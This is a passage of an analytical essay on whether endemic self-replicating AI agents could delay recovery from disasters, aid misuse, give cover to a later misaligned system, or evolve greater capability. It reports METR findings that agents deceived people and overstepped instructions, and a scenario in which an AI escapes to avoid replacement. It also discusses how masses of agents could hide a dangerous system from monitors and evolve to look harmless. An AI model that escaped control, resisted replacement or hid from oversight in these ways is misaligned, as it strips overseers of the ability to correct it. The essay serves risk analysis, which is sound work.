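Still, Dubber and Lazar aim to show a catastrophic risk, which is less severe than an existential one. The definition they use requires enormous losses, and they cite the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as an example near the lower end. They do not explain why a country that lost its power and water to such agents would never regain those services.

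### The agents need electricity too

The main objection to the argument is that agents depend on the same things as the people trying to rebuild. They need electricity and working chips to run, and networks to spread. If a war destroyed the world's grids and data centers, it would also stop the agents, and survivors would dig wells and plant crops without interference from them.

This point is close to decisive for API-based replicators, which stop when nobody is left to host their model. Weight-based replicators would last longer, because cutting the power to a computer does not erase its disk. Some malware on cameras and routers, including Mirai, lives only in working memory and disappears when the device restarts. But an agent that had saved its model and instructions to storage could start again when the power came back. This would not remain possible forever, because chips fail and flash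 memory can lose its contents after some years without electricity. If the power stayed off for several decades, there would be few agents left and hardly any working computers for them to run on.

The agents would do little to block recovery from a small disaster either, since people from unaffected places could bring clean equipment and expertise, as they did for Maersk. The argument therefore requires a disaster between these extremes. Power and networks would have to work in many places, at least for part of the day, so that the agents had somewhere to run. Chip factories and the companies that write security updates would have to not be operating, so that people could neither replace the infected machines nor protect them properly. This could last perhaps a decade or two, until most of the old machines had worn out.

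In the toy model of endemic agents, growth of 10 percent a day leveled off at eight million copies. Suppose that a disaster leaves so few machines within reach that the agents spread by only 2 percent a day. Suppose also that routine removal has stopped, and that each million copies now raises the daily removal rate by only 0.25 percentage points, a quarter of the earlier amount. The population would still level off at eight million, but there might be only a tenth as many working computers. Agents that took up a small share of the world's machines before the disaster could then occupy a large share of those that remained.

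A pandemic fits these conditions better than a nuclear war, because it kills the people who maintain computers but leaves the computers intact. It closely resembles Rodriguez's mildest case, in which half of humanity dies but infrastructure survives. Yet that case leaves four billion survivors, and Rodriguez strongly suspects that at least some regions would keep their critical systems running. The disasters that best preserve the agents therefore also leave people best able to recover, which makes a permanent block much less plausible.

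### Offline equipment and clean backups

People could also prepare for the middle range. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing infrastructure networks into segments, installing manual overrides, and keeping offline copies of records and recovery instructions. They think these measures might be the only way to coordinate a recovery after a widespread infection.

Restoring service by hand has worked on a small scale. In December 2015 attackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, switched the breakers by hand and restored the supply within hours, although the control systems took months to repair. A more automated grid with fewer crews might recover more slowly. Dubber and Lazar say that existing infrastructure often lacks manual fallbacks because these cost money and operators trust their digital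 defenses.

Knowledge is easier to protect, because English Wikipedia fits on a cheap portable drive and a computer that never connects to a network can read it with little risk of infection. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez also stresses the value of preserving knowledge and resources for survivors. Software backups are harder to trust if people made them while the agents were around. But engineers can keep original installation disks offline and copy plain data, such as maps and customer records, onto a clean machine without the old programs.

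These measures would not restore everything. Worldwide payments and just-in-time shipping are hard to run on disconnected computers, and many people could die if food and medicine moved more slowly. However, an industrial society does not need the internet. In 1970 the world had 3.7 billion people, electricity grids, antibiotics and jet aircraft, but hardly any networked computers. Survivors who got back to that level would have time to make new chips and build new networks that the old agents could not enter, although this would be expensive.

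The agents could plausibly delay recovery, but it is very hard to see how they could prevent it permanently. A delay can still be dangerous, because something else could destroy civilization in the meantime. Suppose the agents kept civilization weak for ten extra years, and the yearly chance of a terminal event (the hazard rate) was 0.1 percent during that time. They would then add about one percentage point to the chance of an existential catastrophe after the first disaster. If a disaster of the right kind had a 5 percent chance of happening this century, the agents would add about 1 in 2,000 to the overall risk, half of Ord's figure for nuclear war. All three inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the agents only prolong the dangerous period. They would add more risk if they also raised the hazard rate, for example by making powerful AI easier to misuse.

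## The argument that persistent agents compound with misuse and later misaligned AI

Self-replicating agents could raise the hazard rate if they helped people do harm that those people could not manage alone, or if a later misaligned system took over what the agents had built. In either case, the agents would not need plans of their own. They would provide machines, money, labor or cover for the plans of the people or the misaligned system.

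### METR's account of rogue replication

Much of this thinking goes back to *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities. In the scenario it describes, a capable model gets out of its developer's control, for instance through theft or an open release. Copies of it earn money, buy computing power to run more copies, and evade attempts to shut them down, until there are enough of them to do serious harm. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents reaching a large scale, but gave the threat lower priority than others because it was unclear that a catastrophe would depend on replication. A model that could run a criminal business and hide from the police might be just as dangerous in the hands of one person or inside the company that built it.

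By the following summer, one of METR's top priorities was tracking how far AI tools speed up AI research, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). In early 2026 it returned to uncontrolled agents, this time inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term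 power.

These findings are not fully independent, since the companies could redact information about themselves or silently withdraw. They also predate the summer of 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

The last step of the 2024 chain, from a large population of agents to a catastrophe, remains the least certain after METR's work. The compounding argument is an attempt to explain how that step could happen.

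### People who use the agents

Endemic agents would already be running on other people's machines, and many would be trying to earn money, so someone planning a crime could hire them like freelancers. Someone who found an agent on their own computer could copy its files and rewrite its instructions, and a persuasive person might talk a running agent into a new goal. Even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, but if agents were already endemic, people could misuse them without deploying their own.

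Criminals already rent ordinary malware in this way, but operators such as Emotet's could turn away a customer whose plans would attract too much police attention. A company that hosts a model can also refuse customers. An agent with no operator, trying only to cover its running costs, would have less reason to refuse them. Its training might still make it refuse some jobs, although people can remove such safeguards from an open-weight model.

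How much the agents add to the danger of misuse depends on what the same person could do without them. Anyone can already get help from an open-weight model, so the agents would not add much intelligence. They would add many compromised machines and make the crime somewhat harder to trace to the person who ordered it. These advantages are useful for fraud or an attack on a power grid, but much less useful for making a biological weapon, because a large part of the difficulty is in the laboratory work. The agents would therefore help more with attacks from which societies can recover than with those that might kill nearly everyone. This inference rests on today's bottlenecks and could change if agents became good at running automated laboratories or hiring people to do the work.

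### Ånestrand's scenario

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) branches off from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable models. In Ånestrand's version, self-replicating agents begin to spread in mid-2026, after a developer releases the weights of a capable model. By November there are about 100,000 agents. Some 70 percent exist to earn money, mostly for the people who deployed them, and 20 percent conduct cyberwarfare. Another 7 percent have miscellaneous goals, including helping as many people as possible. The last 3 percent are destructive, in some cases because a curious person told an agent to end humanity. Events have been slower than in the scenario, and in October 2026 Zhou and Freeman still thought that small models might be months away from replicating on cheap devices.

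Someone, possibly an AI, sets up a marketplace called the Black Box where people can hire the agents. Destructive agents contact terrorist groups but are not yet capable enough to help them much with weapons of mass destruction. This changes in early 2027, when China steals Agent-2 and both superpowers release copies of it to fight each other online. A cloud provider notices that some copies are renting its machines, and someone there extracts the weights and sells access. Other people persuade copies to hand over their weights. Within a month, anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2.

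A terrorist group then uses a small cluster of Agent-2 copies to design a pathogen. This still takes several months because the group has outdated equipment and can run only a limited number of experiments. An engineered pandemic breaks out in August 2027, but Ånestrand leaves open whether it came from the terrorists or from careless research.

The agents matter to the scenario mainly because they leak a powerful model. Governments send copies of Agent-2 out into the world, where people can steal them. But a leak takes only a few badly guarded copies, and those copies don't have to persist. Once the terrorists had their own cluster, they would have lost little if the police had removed every other copy the next day. The scenario also leaves open whether people's use of the agents led to mass death, because the pandemic may have had nothing to do with the terrorists.

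The link to the later misaligned system is weaker still. In October 2027, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model and escapes. It then copies itself widely and starts building its successor, Agent-5. Ånestrand's scenario has about 1.7 million agents by then, but they play no part in the escape in his overview. While planning the story, he thought the first agents would be too dumb to be a major concern, and he kept most events the same as in *AI 2027* until Agent-4 escaped. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion that appears to be his, he at first expected larger effects but changed his mind because Agent-2 is so large a model that there could never be more than a few million copies.

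The scenario ends without an existential catastrophe. The United States and China jointly build an aligned superintelligence and introduce secure hardware to cut the agents off from computing power. Agent-5, facing an opponent with more resources, accepts territory in space. A scenario can at best show that a sequence of events is internally consistent, and this one barely connects the early agents to the attempted takeover.

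### What a later misaligned system could inherit

Endemic agents could help a later misaligned system that escaped with nothing. Such a system would need machines to run on, money to spend, and time before anybody noticed it. The agents might have spent years collecting machines. The later system would probably be better at hacking and could seize those machines, or it could pay the agents. It might also win over some of their human supporters. In Ånestrand's scenario, several hundred thousand agents and a few million people campaign together for AI rights, and some countries welcome the agents as workers. Such a movement would also make it politically harder to remove the agents before the later system arrived.

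METR found that the agents it studied could start a small rogue deployment but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. A deployment might survive such an effort if it ran on thousands of machines outside the company that people had tried for years to clean without success. METR did not consider this possibility, and its findings may not apply to those machines, because a company can search its own servers far more easily than anyone can search the world's TV boxes.

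However, a later misaligned AI may gain less from taking over these agents' resources than it seems. Agents that spend their income on making more copies will not have saved much money, and in the scenario most of their earnings go on computing power. Most of their machines would also be poorly suited to running an advanced AI, since the 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's test could run a relatively large model only slowly. A system capable of taking over the world would presumably need data centers, at least for its most difficult reasoning. It could still use cheap devices to send messages, attack other networks and keep going after a setback.

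The cover that endemic agents provide might be worth more to a dangerous AI system than money or machines. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 traces that could reveal an AI system operating outside human control. They include unexpected replication across servers, activity at a pace no human could sustain, and very sophisticated methods used for trivial ends. Endemic agents would leave many of these traces every day. A monitoring team that can investigate 1,000 suspicious systems a day would need ten days to check 10,000 of them and almost three years to check a million. A dangerous system among the million could stay hidden because the team had not reached it yet.

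Investigators could still narrow their search. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look is network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. A small agent that runs entirely on a TV box produces no such traffic, so it would do little to hide a large model that does. API-based replicators would provide more cover, but their providers could cut them off. The background activity would therefore hide a system best while it was small or running on scattered hardware, and less well once it needed enough computing power to attempt a takeover.

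People could also misjudge who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to advise the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. If rogue agents were endemic, all three explanations would be plausible after every attack. A government could disguise its own attack as another outbreak, and people might dismiss the start of an AI takeover as another routine outbreak. They might also blame the wrong country, and mistaken retaliation between nuclear powers could do far more damage than the agents themselves.

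### Would a capable system need the agents?

One reply is that a system able to take over the world could break into machines, earn money and cover its tracks without relying on weaker agents that escaped earlier. Fictional takeovers usually go this way. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI slips out of its company unnoticed and cooperates with the copies still inside. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI seizes a billion devices without help. Neither AI inherits anything from earlier escaped agents.

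This assumes that the later system could easily take over by the time it tries. If AI improves gradually, there may be a period when some systems aim to take over but are not quite able to. The agents' help could matter a good deal during that period. If a system had a 2 percent chance of success alone and a 3 percent chance with the agents, they would account for a third of its chance of success. They would hardly matter once systems had improved enough to have a 90 percent chance alone.

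Help from persistent agents could also lead a later misaligned system to act too soon. A weak system with access to a million machines might try something it would otherwise have put off, fail, and alert everyone to the danger. The agents might also hinder the system by competing for the same hardware, or because people had already secured that hardware in response to them. So even if the later system used the agents, they would not necessarily make a successful takeover more likely.

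### Early outbreaks as a rehearsal

A more hopeful reply is that people would learn from weak agents how to deal with strong ones, much as the Morris worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments respond to the early agents by monitoring computing power and making cloud providers check their customers' identities. He thinks constant crises would sustain the political will to cooperate, and that this is one reason his story ends with power more evenly shared than in *AI 2027*. In the real world, Amodei called for slower progress after OpenAI's agents attacked a single company.

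Outbreaks would also provide practice. Bollinger and colleagues describe their methods as exploratory because, when they wrote in June 2026, there were no confirmed cases to test them on. If agents became endemic, there would be many cases for testing such methods.

The rehearsal argument depends on the lessons carrying over to more capable systems, which the same scenario gives reason to doubt. Agent-2 uses hacking, fraud and help from people to get past the new identity checks, whose designers mostly had weaker models in mind. Defenses that do not rely on outwitting the attacker, such as manual controls on water pumps, should hold up better. Later systems might also learn from the outbreaks, since their training data could include published accounts of how defenders caught earlier agents.

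It also assumes that people keep responding. If people get used to the agents, as they did to Conficker, they will stop learning from them.

Even if both assumptions hold, the benefit comes from the outbreaks, and the agents' persistence adds to it only if people need constant reminding. People could learn many of the same lessons from an outbreak that lasted six months and ended with the removal of every copy, which would leave nothing for a later system to use.

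### How a small yearly risk adds up

Agents that were never removed could be dangerous even if they added very little risk in any one year. If they added a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years would be

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 percent.

The result is very different if the hazard falls. If it starts at *h* a year and halves every *T* years, the total chance over all time is approximately

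1 − e<sup>−*hT*/ln 2</sup>

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With the same starting hazard and a halving time of 50 years, the total is only about 7 percent, and nearly all of that risk comes in the first two centuries. If halving takes 500 years, the chance within the first 1,000 years is about 42 percent. Whether the agents last forever therefore matters less than whether the added hazard falls, and how quickly.

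Only the risk that the agents add matters here, because humanity would face some risk without them. Nobody seems to have estimated this added risk. A rate of 0.1 percent a year is probably much too high, because it comes to almost 10 percent a century, more than half of Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks combined by 2100. A constant rate of 0.001 percent a year would add up to about 1 percent over 1,000 years.

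The philosopher David Thorstad studies how risk accumulates in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if existential risk is 20 percent a century, but almost 1,000 times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent. Thorstad uses the model to argue that people who believe existential risk is very high have less reason than they think to value reducing it, because another catastrophe would probably follow soon anyway.

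He does not discuss self-replicating agents, but his formula can be applied to them. Suppose the agents permanently added one percentage point of risk to every century. In a world that already faced a 20 percent risk per century, the expected future would shrink from 4 centuries to about 3.8. In a world that otherwise faced 0.1 percent, it would shrink by about nine-tenths, from 999 centuries to about 90. People who expect humanity to become very safe therefore have the most reason to worry about a small permanent risk.

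### Whether the added hazard falls

Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that humanity faces a few dangerous centuries and then, if it survives them, a long period of safety. He is skeptical, because technology will keep advancing and may bring new dangers. He thinks one of the better arguments for the hypothesis comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who models societies that spend more on safety as they grow richer. Under a range of assumptions, that spending eventually drives existential risk toward zero.

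Something similar might happen with the agents, since a richer society could replace old devices sooner and pay for better security. But Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's result assumes an optimal use of resources, whereas safety is a global public good and countries will tend to leave it to one another. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with hijacked devices. The harm an infected TV box does falls almost entirely on other people, so its owner has little reason to fix it.

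A steady supply of new agents could also stop the hazard from fading. *Dynamical Models of AI Governability*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, provides a loose analogy. It models AI systems that help build their successors. Some of these systems cooperate with human oversight and some do not, and even the cooperative ones accidentally produce a few uncooperative ones. On the model's central assumptions, the uncooperative share of AI labor settles at about 25 percent instead of falling to zero. That share would be just under 10 percent if the accidents were half as common, or if finding and fixing bad behavior were three to six times as effective. The model does not cover escaped agents, so its percentages do not apply to them. But new escapes and new open-weight releases could replenish the agents in much the same way, and the hazard might then level off instead of halving every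 50 years.

The hazard from later misaligned systems seems unlikely to stay constant for 1,000 years. It should be greatest while powerful AI is new and people are unsure how to control it. The catastrophe comes early if people fail to control it. If they succeed, they will have capable, trustworthy AI that they can use to find and remove the old agents, much as the superpowers do at the end of Ånestrand's scenario. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, as too difficult to settle in one paper, but the long-term threat from the agents depends heavily on it. If AI does end the time of perils, the agents might add to the danger of that transition, perhaps by a percentage point or less, without leaving a permanent hazard.

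Misuse could continue for longer, because some people will probably always want to cause a disaster. The agents currently add little to the worst attacks, because the people who would carry them out mostly lack laboratory skill rather than hijacked devices such as TV boxes. The agents' contribution would grow if those available for hire kept improving.

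## The argument that the population grows more capable

A population of self-replicating AI agents could become better at hacking and hiding than the agents that first escaped. The Conficker worm, by contrast, stopped changing once its operators lost interest in it. The agents could improve in at least three ways. They could switch to a better model that somebody has released. They could pass on what they had learned to their copies. And even if no agent learned anything, the variants that spread best would become more common. The fear is that these improvements would add up until people could no longer contain agents they had tolerated for years as a nuisance.

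### Better models from outside

Suppose an agent on a few hijacked devices runs a model with nine billion parameters, and a company that doesn't know about the agent publishes a better model of the same size. The agent downloads the new model and tries it on some of its past jobs. If the results are better, the agent switches models and keeps its instructions and notes. The lineage becomes more capable without having to develop a better model itself.

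Palisade Research's experiments suggest how much more capable a lineage could become. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, copied itself to a vulnerable machine in 6 to 19 percent of attempts. The newer Qwen3.6-27B is less than a quarter of the size and succeeded in 33 percent. The difference in size slightly overstates the newer model's efficiency, because the older one uses only about ten billion of its parameters at a time and so does less computing per word. But memory is the main limit on cheap devices, and the newer model needs much less of it. Zhou and Freeman expect the trend to continue. If models with up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, by the end of 2026.

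API-based replicators can upgrade even more easily, by calling a different provider's model. Device makers might also do the upgrading. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, discusses a prototype from the security company Dreadnode of malware that uses AI models already on the victim's computer. If televisions came with a built-in model that the manufacturer updated every few months, each update could also improve the agents running on them.

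However, an agent that switched to a new model might not keep its old habits. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* who runs an OpenClaw agent for research found that it was rather passive and kept asking for permission, which the commenter attributed to the underlying model's training. An agent that switched to a model like that might stop and wait for instructions that never came. The surviving lineages would be those that chose models without such habits, or with the safeguards removed.

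### Notes for the next copy

An agent that spends two hours working out how to run a model on an odd kind of router can write down what worked. A copy that lands on the same kind of router then needs only a few minutes.

Zhou and Freeman tested something close to this by asking small models to set up a working AI model on a device and letting them leave notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. The later copies were the same models with better notes, so they improved without further training.

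If setup were the only limit on the agents' growth, this would nearly double their growth rate, and in the toy model of endemic agents the population would roughly double too. But the gain would happen only once, because going from 84 percent to perfect success would speed up growth by less than a fifth, and any further gain would require the agents to learn something other than setup.

The experiment also tested a task that suits notes unusually well. A model either runs on a device or it doesn't, so a copy can tell at once whether the advice was good. Learning to avoid detection is much harder, because an agent that gets caught usually has no chance to write down why. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, complained on X that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents in the study's main replication test, and that the target machines had no passwords. A similar objection applies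 to the notes, because researchers can make sure that each generation receives them, whereas an agent in the wild has to survive long enough to write them and get them to a copy.

Notes can also make an agent worse. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes research by Anthropic in which models played the video game Pokémon Red and could save notes in a folder. After about ten thousand steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written almost a million characters across 413 files and won one of the game's badges. Much of what it wrote soon went out of date, and at one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. The newer Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters across ten files and won four badges. Fable 5 is a stronger model in general, so the notes explain only part of the difference.

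A second test in the same research better isolates the effect of the notes. One notes file put a building on the wrong side of a mountain, and the model that relied on it fell off the same ledge three times before walking back to the previous town. Anthropic then had the model check its notes against the full log of what had happened. The model found the mistake, corrected it, and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

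A population of agents could copy a mistake like that a million times. The agents could also correct it, but checking notes against a log takes computing time, which is scarce on a TV box. At least for now, small models may be closer to Sonnet 3.7 than to Fable 5 in how well they select what to write down.

### Selection among variants

The population could change without any agent deliberately learning anything. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made the general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), starting from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin described. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the ones they come from, and some variants must spread faster than others. Any population that meets these conditions evolves, whether or not its members are alive.

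Agents defined by text files seem to meet all three conditions. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent mutates whenever its model adds something to its personality files or history. Copies inherit the files, usually word for word. The files also affect how well an agent spreads. For example, an agent whose instructions include "always make a backup before starting a job" will leave more copies than one that never makes backups.

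A small advantage is enough. Suppose that one agent in about a thousand has the line about backups, and that this makes its variant grow two percentage points a day faster than the others. If the ratio of the faster variant to the slower one starts at *R*<sub>0</sub>, then after *t* days it is

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*st*</sup>

where *s* is the difference between their growth rates, here 0.02. The faster variant makes up half of the population after 345 days and 99 percent after 575 days. The population as a whole does not have to grow for this to happen, so selection would continue even when defenders were holding the total steady.

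According to the essay, selection acting on the agents' text files could make them better at surviving and spreading, but only within limits set by the underlying model, because no instruction makes a model cleverer than it is. There may still be a lot of room for improvement within those limits. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own software, and kept an archive of the variants from which to breed new ones. The share of real programming problems that the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 percent, even though the underlying model stayed the same. But Zhang and colleagues scored the variants on those problems, whereas nobody would score agents for skill on hijacked devices, where selection would depend only on how many copies they left.

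Agents could also redesign themselves, as the coding agent did. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that biological mutations are random, while an agent can foresee a threat and change before it arrives. Another expects many agents to consider what changes would help them operate better, then launch a copy with those changes. Deliberate redesign should make adaptation faster than in the example, where the useful line arose by luck.

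A third commenter goes further and suggests that a population under this kind of pressure could reach much the same result as runaway self-improvement, even if no single agent was capable of it. The essay's author was less sure, since many evolving lineages die out and much depends on whether the average change helps or hurts. The limit set by the model is another reason for doubt, because to get past it agents would have to retrain the model, which takes far more computing power than running it, or get better hardware. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested small replicators might break into data centers, where they could run larger models.

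### Would selection produce strategic intent?

Evolution often makes replicators simpler. In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray filled a simulated computer, Tierra, with self-copying programs and let them compete for memory and processor time. His first program was 80 instructions long. Soon parasites of 45 instructions evolved that used their neighbors' code to copy themselves. They spread because they were short and quick to copy.

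Self-replicating agents might follow the same pattern, as another commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* argues. Suppose an agent has enough money to buy 500 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). It could give all the money to one copy or split it evenly among 100, enough for five million tokens each. Today's agents are bad at holding on to money, so a single copy may well lose everything to a scam, whereas if one of the hundred is robbed, 99 are left. Biologists call this r-selection, which favors organisms such as weeds and houseflies that produce many offspring and invest little in each.

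An agent in such a population would gain little from strategic intent. Planning years ahead uses computing time that a rival would spend on copying, and the benefits go to every lineage. If one lineage spent a year sabotaging a national cyber-defense agency, every other lineage on the internet would be safer, including those that had spent the year copying themselves. Selection among separate lineages tends to eliminate a trait that burdens only its carriers but benefits everyone.

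Hendrycks is gloomier, concluding that selection will favor AI systems that are selfish, deceive people and seek power. But in his account the main pressure comes from competing companies and militaries, which give more and more control to whichever systems perform best. Planning ahead may well help systems that do complicated work for powerful organizations, but an agent running on somebody's router does no work for such an organization.

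Not every agent would live like that. According to Cybernews, Anthropic's researchers imagine several forms of replication, including a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centers, and a model that cheats people out of computing credits. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests there may also be room, perhaps at a later stage, for agents that make few copies and look after them well. An agent with savings, good servers and human supporters would have something to protect for years, so if selection produced strategic intent anywhere, it would probably be in agents like this.

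Some behavior that looks strategic could evolve without any plan. A commenter expects selection to favor harmful agents that seem helpful, because people remove the ones that don't. Over many generations this could produce agents that are very good at appearing harmless, just as some flies evolved to look like wasps. Another commenter suggested measuring whether agents' personalities drift toward seeking power as they are copied. The essay's author agreed that this would be useful research if done carefully, but for now the answer is mostly guesswork.

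Agents could also acquire strategic intent much more directly, by upgrading to an open-weight model that already had it. Whether that happens depends on how companies train their models and has little to do with selection among agents.

### What parasites suggest about harm

Clark wrote that self-replicating AI malware would need "a parasitic relationship with the underlying machines", because language models take up so much space and computing power. Biologists have a well-developed theory of how much harm parasites evolve to do to their hosts. A parasite that grows faster in the body is often more infectious, but it may also kill the host sooner, leaving it less time to spread. Selection should therefore favor an intermediate level of harm.

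The standard example is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. It killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the most common strains were somewhat less deadly, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pass the virus on. Most infected rabbits still died, however.

Agents could face the same trade-off. Suppose a quiet agent makes 0.1 copies of itself a day and defenders shut down 2 percent of quiet agents daily, while a greedy agent makes 0.3 copies a day but attracts enough attention that defenders shut down 10 percent of greedy agents daily. The average lifespan is one divided by the daily removal rate, so a quiet agent lasts 50 days on average and makes five copies, while a greedy one lasts ten days and makes three.

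While there are plenty of free devices, the greedy agents still outgrow the quiet ones, growing by 20 percent a day compared with 8 percent. But when only a fifth of the vulnerable devices are free, both kinds copy themselves at a fifth of their original rate. Each quiet agent then makes 0.02 copies a day, just enough to replace losses. Each greedy agent makes 0.06 copies a day, but a tenth of the greedy agents are removed daily, so they die out. An endemic population should therefore become quieter over time, but every new kind of vulnerable device could let the greedy agents spread again. So could a disaster that stopped removal, because greedy agents would no longer be removed faster than quiet ones.

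The comparison fails because an agent can harm people without harming its host. A virus that kills its rabbit loses its host, but an agent that steals a stranger's savings does no damage to the TV box it runs on. Selection would discourage agents from slowing the box down or attracting police attention, but not from committing fraud that nobody traces or causing damage that takes ten years to appear. An agent can also move to another machine before anyone shuts it down, whereas a virus in a dying rabbit needs a mosquito to carry it to a new host. The theory therefore predicts that long-established agents will be hard to notice, but it gives much less reason to expect them to be harmless.

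### Growth relative to defenders

Defenders also improve as AI does, so more capable agents are not necessarily harder to cope with. In the toy model, if better AI doubles the agents' growth rate, routine removal, and the extra removal that each additional million copies provokes, the population still settles at eight million. Agents could become a thousand times more capable without becoming a bigger problem, provided that removal kept pace with their growth.

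Defenders start with an advantage, because the best models are closed and the agents that are hardest to remove depend on open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, were about seven months behind the American frontier. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* thought open models would take six to nine months to match the best models of early 2026. These figures are for the strongest open models, which need data-center hardware. A model small enough to run on cheap devices would be further behind.

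A fixed lag becomes a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate by METR that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month lag equals more than eleven months of progress at the old pace. The lag itself may also grow if AI speeds up research mainly at the companies with the best models. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

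Few defenders can use the best models. Anthropic has not released the systems behind its acceleration, which it finished training between July and October 2026. Those systems help the owner of a TV box only if someone uses them to build a better defense and gets it onto the box.

AI is good at finding and fixing software flaws. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. But a shortage of patches is not the main reason that old devices stay infected, as Conficker's long survival showed. AI-assisted defense may therefore widen the gap between well-run networks, which install patches within hours, and neglected devices, which never install them. The agents could then keep improving on neglected devices even as they fell behind on well-run networks.

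Selection would work against any agents that defenders released onto those devices, as in Clark's idea of white blood cells. When commenters on *Personality Self-Replicators* discussed something similar, the essay's author pointed out that a defensive agent has to spend effort on being useful, while its rivals can put everything into spreading. Other things being equal, the rivals will win. Defensive agents that copied themselves could also mutate into harmful ones. A commenter replied that people could give the defenders an advantage by supplying them with money and machines and denying these to their rivals. That might well work, but the defenders would then depend on human support to survive, and they would be only as reliable as the people paying for them.

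Agents may also find it easier to pass as trustworthy as their accounts age. A commenter who runs an identity service for AI agents finds that an account's age is a good sign of whether to trust it. Anyone can create 99 cryptocurrency addresses in 30 seconds, but would have to wait two years for a two-year-old one. The commenter has a product to promote, but the point seems right for new agents. Agents that had been endemic for a decade would have plenty of old accounts.

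### When defenders stop improving

The agents would gain most if they kept improving while the defenders stopped. Amodei and others have called for slower AI development, and a pause at the leading companies might seem to create this situation. But the case remains hypothetical. In late November 2026, *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, still covered new models from OpenAI and Google and discussed how the industry might pace itself.

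The effect of a pause in training stronger AI would depend on who paused. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind closed ones. If the closed companies stopped completely and everyone else carried on at the same speed, the gap would close in six months. If the closed companies slowed to half speed instead, it would take a year. In practice, open-weight developers might slow down too, since some of them learn from the closed models. Defenders would lose their lead in models, but they could still use existing AI to write patches, replace old routers or hunt for infected machines.

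A pause that also covered open-weight models would cut off the agents' supply of upgrades. They could still improve through notes and selection, but only within the limits of a model that is no longer improving. If over several years they raised their growth rate from 10 to 15 percent a day while defenders did nothing new, the population in the toy model would settle at 13 million instead of eight million, which is worse but still the same kind of problem.

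A war or pandemic that stopped all security work would be more dangerous. Nobody would be releasing better models, so the agents would still face the same limit, but nobody would be closing the holes they found. Each successful trick would keep working and would spread through the population in the notes. Removal would also have largely stopped, so selection would no longer favor quiet agents. The agents that obstructed rebuilding might then be greedier than the ones people were used to, and better adapted to the remaining old machines. These changes make a long delay in recovery more likely than it would be if the agents had stayed the same. They would hardly help the agents against new hardware that survivors build and keep apart from the old networks, because the agents would have no access to it and so could not adapt to it.

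## Whether the agents can establish themselves and be removed

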